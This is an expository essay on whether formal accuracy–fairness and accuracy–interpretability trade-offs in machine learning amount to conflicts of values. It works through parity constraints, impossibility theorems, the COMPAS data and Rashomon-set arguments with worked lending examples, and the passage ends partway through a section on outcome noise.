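# Accuracy, fairness and interpretability in machine learning: do the formal trade-offs show conflicts of values?

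## The two trade-offs and the claim that values conflict

In machine learning, a model's measured accuracy can fall when its developers require it to meet a statistical test of fairness, or to be simple enough for people to understand. Researchers call these losses the accuracy–fairness trade-off and the accuracy–interpretability trade-off. Both concern the predictive models that banks, courts, hospitals and employers use in decisions about people. A common reading treats each trade-off as a conflict between values, so that a society that wants fairer or more understandable decisions must accept less accurate ones. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) calls this reading "direct correspondence", because it takes a formal trade-off between properties of a model to be a conflict between the values those properties are named after. Fazelpour rejects this reading, although other philosophers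 rely on it.

### How a classifier turns records into decisions

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. For example, a bank may want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It starts with records of past borrowers, each with features (income, debts, missed payments) and a label (whether the person repaid). A learning algorithm searches a large collection of possible rules for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on those records. The bank then applies that rule to new applicants.

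The label is the *recorded outcome*, which may differ from the *intended outcome*, the one the decision-maker cares about. For example, a hospital may want to find its sickest patients but have records only of what each patient's care cost.

Many classifiers first give each person a risk score, which estimates the probability of an outcome, and then use a decision threshold to turn the score into a yes or a no. If a bank considers a bad loan exactly as bad as turning away a good customer, the best threshold is one half, so it should approve anyone more likely than not to repay. If it considers bad loans worse, it should require a higher probability of repayment.

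*Predictive accuracy*, in its simplest form, is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the recorded outcome. Developers measure it on records they held back from training, because a rule can fit the quirks of its training data and do worse on new cases. This share is misleading when the outcome is rare. If one person in a hundred has a disease, a test that is negative for everybody is 99% accurate. Many studies therefore report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. Both measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so any errors in the records affect both.

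### Parity constraints

Most formal fairness criteria are *parity constraints*, which require some statistic of the model's predictions to be equal across groups. An invented example shows the main ones. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and knows which of them would repay a loan, though no real bank could know this. In group A 60 would repay, and in group B 40 would. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' *base rates*. The bank's model approves 60 people in A, of whom 48 would repay, and 30 in B, of whom 24 would. Its predictions are correct for 154 of the 200 applicants, or 77%.

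*Selection parity* (also called statistical or demographic parity) requires the bank to approve equal shares of each group. The model fails because it approves 60% of A and 30% of B. *Error-rate parity* requires equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, or both. The true positive rate is the share of good payers whom the bank approves. The model fails here too, because it approves 80% of good payers in A and only 60% in B. Some researchers instead ask for *predictive parity*, which requires an approval to mean the same thing in each group. The model passes, because 80% of the people it approves in each group would repay.

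The bank could reach parity by approving more applicants from group B, in descending order of score. Of the next 20 people, 8 would repay and 12 would not. Of the 10 after that, 3 would repay and 7 would not.

| Rule | Approved (A / B) | Good payers approved (A / B) | Bad payers approved (A / B) | Approved who would repay (A / B) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 60% / 30% | 80% / 60% | 30% / 10% | 80% / 80% | 77% |
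| Error-rate parity | 60% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 80% / 64% | 75% |
| Selection parity | 60% / 60% | 80% / 88% | 30% / 42% | 80% / 58% | 73% |

Accuracy falls because each further batch contains more people who would default than people who would repay. The bank could also have rejected more of group A, or combined the two approaches, with a different loss of accuracy. The constraints also conflict with each other. Every row of the table violates at least one of them, and theorems show that some of these conflicts are unavoidable when base rates differ.

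As Fazelpour describes, developers can write the constraint into the training procedure, add a penalty for violating it, or set a different threshold for each group after training.

### What interpretability means and why people want it

Interpretability has no comparable arithmetic. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature and found that the word covered several distinct ideas. *Simulatability* means that a person could work through every calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each part of the model has a plain meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree picks out patients with high blood pressure. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it settles on a single solution. People produce *post-hoc explanations* after training to make sense of a model's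 predictions, for example by pointing to similar past cases, but these explanations do not necessarily show how the model works.

These ideas do not correspond to familiar types of model. Lipton points out that a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, even though decision trees have a reputation for being readable.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. For tabular data, these constraints usually include sparsity, meaning few variables or few rules. The scoring systems that doctors use, for example, are often short enough to memorise. Sparsity makes little sense for photographs, because using only a handful of pixels would not make an image classifier easier to understand. Large comparisons need measures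 that can be counted, but many aspects of interpretability depend on people's subjective judgement. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which tests methods classed as interpretable on 216 datasets, therefore uses structural proxies such as the size of a tree and the sparsity of a linear model.

An *interpretability constraint* is a restriction to models that people can understand in some specified sense. Many post-hoc methods impose no such constraint. They work on any model, so they don't reduce accuracy. The worry is that their explanations only approximate the model and may misdescribe how it produced its output.

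People mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends, which vary widely. They mention trust most often, but Lipton argues that if trust is just confidence that a model performs well, a demonstrably accurate model should earn it without being readable. Rudin and colleagues claim more modestly that a readable model lets its users decide whether to trust it.

Safety is a stronger case. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as *less* likely to die, which was true in the records because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model for triage would have taken that treatment away. A doctor who can read the model might spot this danger, which a high accuracy score on the same records would not reveal.

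A third purpose is contestation, a person's ability to challenge a decision. Lipton argues that this requires an explanation based on claims that could turn out to be false, and a way to change the decision if they do. Unreliable explanations defeat this purpose. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) calls fragile methods counter-productive because they give people a mistaken picture of the model's reasoning and a false sense of security.

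Finally, an interpretable model may help an expert make better decisions. Lipton compares an expert using an uninterpretable model to a doctoral student who asks an advisor where to submit a paper and gets only the name of a conference. The answer may be right, but the student cannot combine it with what she already knows.

### The set picture

Both kinds of constraint have the same mathematical form. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the full set of models that a developer could choose from, and $\hat{L}(h)$ for the error of a model $h$ on the data. A constraint shrinks the choice to a subset $\mathcal{H}_C$: the models with equal selection rates, say, or the trees with at most ten branches. It follows at once that

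$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_C} \hat{L}(h) \;\ge\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{L}(h).$$

The best model in the restricted set cannot beat the best model in the full set, because the full set contains every model in the restricted set. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, stress that this depends little on what interpretability is. The inequality holds for any subset, including one chosen at random.

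It also permits the two sides to be equal, and the size of the gap is what matters. Fazelpour defines the *set of accurate models* as every model whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one, $h^*$:

$$\mathcal{H}_A = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{L}(h) \le \hat{L}(h^*) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Other authors call it the Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If $\mathcal{H}_A$ and $\mathcal{H}_C$ overlap, the developer can meet the constraint and lose at most $\varepsilon$. If they do not, the constraint costs more than $\varepsilon$, however well the developer chooses. (Somebody has to decide how large a margin counts as small, and a bank and a cancer clinic may well disagree.)

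Whether the sets overlap is an empirical question for each problem. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts that when a researcher named Hoadley built credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, he found that every model with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test sample. A developer in that position can choose among those models on other grounds without losing performance. Results for fairness vary more. In one evaluation in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), adjusting three models after training removed about 96% of the gap in selection rates from each, but accuracy fell by 16 percentage points in one model and by only 1 in another.

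Where there is a trade-off, researchers often draw it as a curve. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) scores each classifier on its accuracy and on the gap between the groups' selection rates. A classifier is on the *Pareto frontier* if improving either score would make the other worse.

The inequality only compares the best models in each set, but a learning algorithm working from a finite sample may not find the best one. Searching a smaller set can bring it closer, so a constrained model can be more accurate on new cases than an unconstrained one without contradicting the inequality.

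### From a lower score to a conflict of values

Both trade-offs began outside machine learning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces today's parity constraints to American research on educational and employment tests between 1966 and 1976. As part of that research, Richard Darlington wrote in 1971 about an optimum balance between accuracy and cultural factors. Economists argued over whether antidiscrimination rules make labour markets less efficient, and *Equality and Efficiency* (Lundberg, 1989) presents a model in which an equal-opportunity rule makes them more efficient. Statisticians were weighing accuracy against ease of interpretation by the 1990s.

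Writers often move from a formal result to a claim about values in a single sentence. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) introduce a survey about automated decisions in hiring, lending, insurance and sentencing. They list privacy, fairness and resistance to manipulation as goals, then write that prioritising one "comes at the cost of another, forcing a choice". They cite technical work on models as evidence for these trade-offs, but they ask the public to choose between values.

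A *value conflict*, in the sense that matters here, is a situation in which no available course of action serves one value better without serving another worse. To get there from a drop in a model's score takes five steps:

1. **The constraint lowers measured accuracy.** No model that satisfies it lies in the set of accurate models. Theorems can show when this has to happen, and measurements on datasets show how often it does and by how much.
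2. **Measured accuracy tracks what decision-makers value.** The recorded outcome has to be a good stand-in for the intended one, and about equally good for every group. Case reports of models that learned from misleading data bear on this most directly.
3. **The constraint tracks fairness or understanding.** Equal selection rates must be something that fairness calls for in the case at hand, and a ten-branch tree must leave its users understanding more than they otherwise would. The first is a matter for philosophical argument, with surveys and citizens' juries as evidence of what the public means by fairness. The second is open to experiment.
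4. **Properties of the model carry over to decisions.** A judge or loan officer often sees the score and then decides, so accuracy at the model level may not survive at the *system level*, where people and organisations use the model. Experiments with people who work with predictions test this.
5. **The effects last.** Borrowers change their behaviour, staff learn which predictions to rely on, and developers retrain the model on data that its own decisions helped to produce. Here the evidence comes from simulations and from studies after deployment.

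The inference needs all five. If one fails in some case, the drop in accuracy is not evidence that the values conflict there, though they may still conflict for reasons unrelated to the model.

Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when a model's score on test data fails to capture the real consequences of using it. If so, people tend to impose interpretability constraints in just those settings where a lower score is a poor guide to what has been lost, which gives some reason to doubt the second step.

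The first step also implicitly assumes that the given models and data are the only options. A formal trade-off holds for a particular set of models and a particular dataset, but a value conflict has to hold for everything the decision-maker could do. A bank, for example, can collect better records or change what it predicts. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, notes that research on fair machine learning usually presumes a trade-off, and cites work in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by gathering more data or accounting for bias in their existing data.

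Discrimination law and policy guidance affect who has to check the five steps, and whether a decision-maker who reports a trade-off must first look for a model that avoids it. They cannot show that any of the steps is true.

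## What theorems show about accuracy and fairness

To prove that a parity constraint has to lower the best achievable accuracy, one needs to know the form of the best decision rule with and without the constraint. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) derived both rules for courts that decide which defendants to detain before trial.

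### Why parity needs a different threshold for each group

A decision rule $d$ takes what the court knows about a defendant, $X$, and gives a probability of detention between 0 and 1. Let $Y$ be 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime on release and 0 otherwise, and let $p(X)$ be the probability that $Y$ is 1, given what the court knows. Detaining someone has a cost $c$, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues measure in crimes prevented. A court that sets $c$ at 0.2 would jail up to five people to prevent one violent crime. The utility of a rule is the crime it prevents minus the cost of the detentions:

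$$u(d,c)=\mathbb{E}[Y\,d(X)]-c\,\mathbb{E}[d(X)]=\mathbb{E}\big[d(X)\,(p(X)-c)\big].$$

In the last expression, detaining a person adds $p(X)-c$ to the total, which is positive if the person's risk is above $c$ and negative if it is below. So the court does best by detaining everyone whose risk is at least $c$ and releasing everyone else. The threshold is the same for all groups because $c$ is the same for everybody. Maximizing accuracy is the special case $c=\tfrac12$, in which a needless detention is as bad as a missed crime.

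Now suppose the court must detain the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the court does best by detaining the riskiest people in each group. If one group has a higher proportion of high-risk people, the groups' risk cut-offs differ. The court then releases some people in one group who are riskier than some it detains in the other, which lowers $u$.

Among rules with equal false positive rates, the best is again one that sets a risk threshold for each group. Suppose a rule detains 100 people with a 10% risk of offending and releases others in the same group with a 60% risk. Of the 100 detainees, 90 would not have offended. The court could instead release all 100 and detain 225 of the riskier people, of whom 90 would not have offended either. The group's false positive rate would stay the same, but the court would prevent 135 crimes instead of 10. A swap of this kind improves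 any rule that detains some people while releasing riskier people in the same group.

The group thresholds could coincide by luck, if the two distributions of risk happened to line up. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this unlikely in practice. Outside that case the constraint has a cost, however cleverly the developer builds the model. (The proof assumes that risk is spread smoothly between 0 and 1, with no clusters of people at exactly the same value, which is a mild condition.)

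Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the result to a much wider family of fairness measures, and to partial fairness, where the decision-maker narrows a gap without closing it. They compare all possible rules that use a given set of features. The Pareto frontier still consists of group-specific thresholds on $p(X)$, and its position depends only on the population, the stakes for both sides and the chosen measure of fairness. Under some measures, however, the optimal rule selects people *below* a threshold. For example, to equalise repayment rates among approved borrowers, a bank may have to reject the safest applicants in one group. Few people would call that fair, so a rule on the frontier is not necessarily a sensible option.

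Nobody knows $p(X)$ exactly, either. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that finding the frontier requires full knowledge of the data distribution. They calculate how far from the frontier a designer with limited data may end up, and find that having limited data affects the groups unequally. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) offers a way to estimate the frontier on real datasets, using labels that give each case a probability instead of a yes or no.

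### The estimates for Broward County

The theorem does not give the size of the loss. To estimate it, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had compiled the records to study COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted a defendant as violent if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years.

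They trained their own risk model on everything in the records except race. Its AUC was 0.75, against 0.73 for COMPAS. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The constraints remove different parts of this disparity, at different costs:

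| Constraint | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The last column gives the relative increase in violent crime by released defendants, compared with the single threshold. These figures depend on holding detention at 30%, because the court must then release a higher-risk person for each low-risk person it detains to meet the constraint. A court that could also change how many people it detains would have more ways to meet the constraint, and could do at least as well by its own measure $u$.

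### A loan example

Suppose a bank that lends by the same logic has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Based on its records, 60 applicants in group A have a 0.8 chance of repaying and 40 have a 0.3 chance. In group B, 30 have a 0.8 chance, 15 have a 0.4 chance and 55 have a 0.3 chance. The bank weighs both kinds of mistake equally, so it approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5. It makes 90 loans, to 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

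The bank expects to be right for 80% of the people it approves and for 60% or 70% of those it rejects, depending on their chances. This comes to 147.5 correct predictions out of 200, or 73.75%.

| Rule | Approved (A / B) | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 0.5 | 60 / 30 | 73.75% |
| Equal shares, still 90 loans | 45 / 45 | 67.75% |
| Equal shares, any number of loans | 60 / 60 | 69.25% |

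To approve 45 people in each group, the bank has to turn down 15 applicants in group A whose chance of repaying is 0.8 and accept 15 in group B whose chance is 0.4, which lowers its accuracy by 6 percentage points. If the bank can make more than 90 loans, approving 60 people in each group also achieves parity and lowers accuracy by only 4.5 points. So a quarter of the loss that seemed to come from parity came from the cap on loans.

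### Fairness criteria that conflict with each other

Another set of theorems concerns conflicts between fairness criteria, though writers sometimes cite it to support the claim that accuracy and fairness conflict. These theorems came out of the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica correctly reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that the score met predictive parity, since a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

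Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both findings could hold. For any group with base rate $p$, the false positive rate (FPR), the true positive rate (TPR) and the share of positive predictions that are correct (PPV) obey the identity

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

If PPV is the same in both groups but $p$ differs, the groups must also differ in FPR, TPR or both. In Chouldechova's version of the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a score with the same PPV and TPR in both groups would give Black defendants an FPR about 1.6 times that of white defendants.

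Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions. Calibration requires that, in each group, a fraction $v$ of the people who score $v$ have the outcome. The two balance conditions require that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people without it do too. Call these averages $s_1$ and $s_0$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so every group satisfies

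$$p = p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p\,(1-s_1)=(1-p)\,s_0.$$

Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this only if $s_1=1$ and $s_0=0$, that is, if the score predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They add that the result applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms.

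Selection parity conflicts with error-rate parity for a similar reason. A group with base rate $p$ has a selection rate of $p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$. If both error rates are equal across groups, the selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) concludes that the two constraints hold together only if base rates are equal or the classifier is no better than chance. In its invented example, a mortgage lender meets both constraints by passing 30% of younger workers and 30% of experienced workers to the next stage, but it passes 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not.

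Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, bring these results together. When base rates differ, no imperfect score that carries any information about the outcome can meet two of the following: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score. They also prove that a model can pass any finite list of parity tests and still fail some further test, as long as the groups' data differ at all. (Nothing guarantees that the further test measures something people care about.)

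None of these proofs relies on the premise that a constraint lowers accuracy, and one kind of conflict can occur without the other. Suppose a bank knows for certain who will repay in two groups of 100, with base rates of 60% and 40%. It can meet error-rate parity and predictive parity together without making any mistakes, but selection parity would force at least 20 wrong decisions. Equal base rates remove the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that parity can still make decisions worse. Two groups may have the same average risk while one has more people at the extremes, and then a single threshold gives unequal detention rates.

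The incompatibility theorems therefore bear on whether fairness requires parity. If two criteria cannot both hold when base rates differ, fairness cannot require both in those cases, and someone has to argue for one over the other. The single threshold is arguably fair too, since it holds everyone to the same standard of risk. In Broward County, the apparent choice between safety and fairness is therefore partly a choice between two ideas of fairness, one of which also serves safety.

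### What sets the size of the cost

A proof that some cost exists is compatible with a very small one. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, explain what determines its size. Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that someone with features $x$ has the outcome, and $c$ for the threshold that would be best without a constraint. The cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\eta(X)-c|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{the constraint changes the decision}\}\,\big].$$

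This quantity depends on how many decisions the constraint changes and on how clear-cut those decisions were. When $c$ is one half, the loss of accuracy is twice as large as it. In the loan example, the bank reaches 60 approvals in each group by changing its decision on 15 people whose chances lie 0.1 below the threshold and 15 whose chances lie 0.2 below it. The loss of accuracy is therefore $2\times(15\times0.1+15\times0.2)/200$, or 4.5 percentage points, as before.

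A constraint changes many clear-cut decisions when the features that predict the outcome also predict group membership. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with a population in which each person has a single feature, a number between −1 and 1. A person has the outcome if the number is above 0, and belongs to the protected group if it is above $t$. When $t$ is 0, group and outcome coincide, so any step towards parity makes the predictions worse. As $t$ rises, the two match less closely, and the decision-maker can require more parity without making the predictions worse, up to the level the unconstrained rule already has.

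They also prove that, when fairness is measured as a difference between selection rates, the curve of lost accuracy is convex, so each further step of the same size towards parity loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. The bank can halve the gap in approval rates, from 30 points to 15, by approving the group B applicants whose chance is 0.4, which lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. Closing the rest of the gap means approving people whose chance is 0.3, which lowers accuracy by another 3 points. A decision-maker who considers only full parity or none would overlook the option of halving the gap for a third of the total loss in accuracy.

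Smola and Smola find a related pattern when developers remove group information from the features before training. The wider the gap in base rates, the more fairness the developer has to give up to keep the same predictive signal.

### When the constraint makes predictions better

All of these losses of accuracy are measured against the recorded outcome. If the records are wrong in a way that disadvantages one group, a constraint that lowers accuracy on the records can raise accuracy on the true outcomes. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that for one kind of bias, among rules with equal true positive rates across groups, the rule that is most accurate on the biased records is also the most accurate rule overall for the true population.

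Their model has a group A with reliable records and a disadvantaged group B with biased ones. Some people in B who have the good outcome are missing from the data or wrongly labelled as having the bad one. For example, take 90 people in group B whom the best rule would approve, of whom 60 would repay and 30 would not. If two thirds of those who would repay are missing from the records, the bank sees 20 good payers and 30 bad ones, so its learning algorithm rejects people like these. Rejection is the right decision for 60% of the people in the records, but for only 33% of the actual 90. Approving all 90 would be right for 67% of them.

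The constraint helps because a bank that rejects all the good payers in group B must also reject all the good payers in group A, where the records are accurate and the mistakes would be numerous. The constraint still works when the bank checks it on biased records, because in this model good payers go missing at random. Those who remain are a fair sample, so a rule approves the same share of them as of good payers in the full population.

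The theorem needs strong assumptions. In the true population, the best rule must approve equal shares of both groups and have the same error rate in each, and its errors must occur at random. Together, these assumptions imply that the true base rates are equal. Group B also must not be too large, nor the outcome too noisy. If B is at most a quarter of the population, these limits are met as long as the best rule errs less than a third of the time, however severe the bias.

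The choice of constraint also matters. Requiring equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates works if good payers are missing from the records, but fails if the records mislabel them. Selection parity, which requires approving equal shares of each group, fails even in a simple case where half of each group would repay, the best rule makes no errors and half of B's good payers are missing. The best rule would then approve half of the people on record in A but a third of those in B, so selection parity would exclude it.

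In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2024, first posted in 2023), Sharma and Deshpande show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and that the errors need not be equally likely for everyone. They also drop the assumption about how errors arise, provided that the best classifier among those allowed to leave uncertain cases undecided already has equal true positive rates. The constrained rule then agrees with that classifier on the cases the classifier decides. Another version of the result holds for any set of models, provided that the best one is fair and would remain the best under small distortions of the data.

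They also give conditions under which selection parity recovers the best rule. The numbers in Blum and Stangl's counterexample appear to satisfy these conditions, so the two results conflict unless the papers check parity on different data. If the same bias acts on the records repeatedly, it can push the recorded chance for everyone in group B towards zero, and the constraint then no longer helps. Sharma and Deshpande themselves call such models of bias too simple to represent historical and social bias truthfully.

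The assumption of equal base rates matters most here. If the true base rates are equal, the best rule already has equal true positive rates, so the apparent trade-off comes entirely from the biased records. But a bank cannot learn from those records whether its true base rates are equal. It needs outside evidence, such as the studies Blum and Stangl cite in which two groups commit certain crimes at similar rates but police arrest one group far more often. Without such evidence, the theorem shows only that a measured loss of accuracy could be a real gain in accuracy.

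Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue for a more general explanation in *Position* and illustrate it with a simulation. They describe each goal for a model as a requirement that its behaviour stay the same when something else changes. Fairness requires predictions to stay the same when a person's group changes. A model can become more accurate on past data by using any correlation that predicts the outcome, including those that run through group membership. Accuracy and fairness are therefore incompatible if the developer applies the fairness requirement to every such correlation at once.

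To fix this, they draw a causal graph and block only the unacceptable paths. In their hypothetical hospital, a patient's age affects readmission through laboratory results, a legitimate route. Age also affects the prediction through the type of insurance, which they treat as an unfair stand-in for age. A standard fairness penalty weakened both routes and substantially lowered accuracy. A model built with the graph removed the insurance route and kept the one through laboratory results.

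The researchers simulated a single artificial population, chosen because it showed the trade-offs clearly, so the result doesn't show how often the remedy works. The simulation also measures success by accuracy after specified changes in the world instead of accuracy on past data, for which the theorem of Corbett-Davies and colleagues still holds. Somebody must also decide which paths are acceptable before the method can be used. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some disagreements about this are disagreements about values, which a causal graph makes explicit but does not remove.

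### What the theorems hold fixed

Every result about a frontier assumes a fixed set of features. Suppose the bank in the loan example starts collecting rent records. Among the 55 applicants in group B with a recorded 0.3 chance of repaying, the records identify 15 whose chance is 0.8, while the other 40 have a chance of about 0.11. A single threshold now approves 60 people in A and 45 in B, with an expected accuracy of 78.25%. If the bank instead approves 60 in each group to reach full parity, its accuracy is 76.75%. Parity still lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, as the theorem would suggest, but the bank is more accurate with parity now than it was without parity before it had the rent records. These numbers are chosen to make the point, and if the rent records had identified good risks in group A instead, the gap in approvals would have widened.

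The recorded outcome is also fixed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wanted to measure violent crime but had only arrest data, and they note that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could make Black defendants look riskier than white defendants who behave the same way. They think this matters less for violent crimes than for minor offences, because the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crimes matches victims' reports of who committed them. The loan example has the same weakness, since its accuracy figures would change if the records understated how many people in group B repay.

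Finally, the theorems limit what the decision-maker can do. The court in the proof can only jail or release people, and jailing any of them has the same cost $c$. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention that the court could instead raise the threshold and wrongly detain fewer people in every group. It could also send risky defendants to community supervision instead of jail, so that each false positive does less harm even if the gap in false positive rates stays as wide. Theorems about thresholds can't settle whether supervision would prevent as much violent crime as jail, because that depends on how well supervision works.

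## What theorems show about accuracy and interpretability

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* recounts that he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His own random forests, which combine many trees, predicted better, but he accepted that doctors could not interpret fifty trees hooked together.

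Breiman was generalising from experience. The set inequality compares only the best models in each class, and developers working from a limited sample rarely find them.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite and colleagues analyse what happens when a developer picks the model with the fewest mistakes on the training data, first from a full class of models and then from only the interpretable ones. Write $L(h)$ for a model's error on new cases and $\hat h$ for the model the developer picks from a class $\mathcal{H}$. Its error has two parts:

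$$L(\hat h)=\underbrace{\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}L(h)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{L(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}L(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error that results when the developer picks a model that did best on the sample but isn't the best in the class.

A restriction to interpretable models can only raise the approximation error or leave it alone, but it tends to lower the estimation error. Suppose that no model in the class has a training error more than $G$ away from its error on new cases. The chosen model's error on new cases is then at most its training error plus $G$. Its training error is no higher than that of the truly best model, which is at most that model's real error plus $G$. So the estimation error is at most $2G$. A smaller class has the same $G$ or a smaller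 one, because it contains fewer models that could fit the sample by luck. (This lowers the ceiling on the estimation error, which makes a fall likely but doesn't guarantee one.)

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan records. The full class has an approximation error of 0.10 and an estimation error of 0.06, while the interpretable class has an approximation error of 0.12 and an estimation error of 0.02. In the standard bounds, $G$ shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so having 100 times as many records cuts both estimation errors to a tenth.

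| Loan records | Error, full class | Error, interpretable class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 + 0.060 = 0.160 | 0.12 + 0.020 = 0.140 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 + 0.030 = 0.130 | 0.12 + 0.010 = 0.130 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 + 0.006 = 0.106 | 0.12 + 0.002 = 0.122 |

The constraint makes the bank's predictions better with 1,000 records but worse with 100,000. The loss grows towards 2 percentage points as the bank collects more data, but never exceeds that. So a small clinic that finds no trade-off and a large lender that finds one may both be right, even if their prediction problems are otherwise alike.

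### Why many accurate models might include a simple one

If the two classes have nearly the same approximation error, the constraint lowers accuracy only slightly, however much data there is. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr look for conditions under which this happens. Their idea is that when a complex class contains many accurate models, some of them are probably simple.

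They begin with an artificial case in which a complex class has 100,000 models, 1% of them accurate, and the simple class consists of 526 models drawn from it at random. The simple class then has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one accurate model.

In real data the accurate share is far smaller. One study used 38 public datasets to estimate what share of decision trees seven levels deep came within 5 percentage points of the lowest error achieved by any of five standard algorithms. The shares classed as large were around $10^{-37}$ per cent. That is still an enormous number of trees, since 20 yes-or-no features allow roughly $10^{204}$ trees of that depth. But the same features allow at most about $3\times10^{11}$ trees three levels deep, and a random sample of that many seven-level trees would almost certainly contain no accurate model.

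The argument therefore depends on where the simple models lie. The main theorem assumes that every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it, one whose predictions differ from its own by at most a small distance $\delta$. The accurate models form a region in the space of all models. If a ball of radius $\delta$ fits inside this region, the simple model near the ball's centre is also in the region, so it is accurate. If ten separate balls fit, the region contains at least ten simple models. The theorem also assumes that a small change in a model's predictions changes its measured loss only slightly.

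This result depends mainly on the assumption of closeness. If the best complex model has a simple neighbour that makes nearly the same predictions, that neighbour is nearly as accurate, even if few other accurate models exist. But the assumption can fail. Suppose the people who repay are exactly those with an odd number of "yes" answers to ten questions, and every combination of answers is equally common. A decision tree that uses nine or fewer answers for each applicant does no better than a coin toss, while a tree that uses all ten is always right.

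Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest checking indirectly, by running several standard algorithms and seeing whether they perform about equally well. The algorithms did so on every dataset with a large share of accurate models, but also on some with a small share, so equal performance only suggests that the share is large. The 5-point margin for counting a model as accurate is also generous, since a lender with 100,000 applicants could make 5,000 extra mistakes with such a model. However, the researchers report that their results were not sensitive to the choice of margin.

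### How noise in the outcome helps simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why data about people often seem to allow many accurate models. They point to noise, randomness in the outcome that the recorded features cannot predict. For example, whether a prisoner reoffends within two years of release may depend on whether he finds a job.

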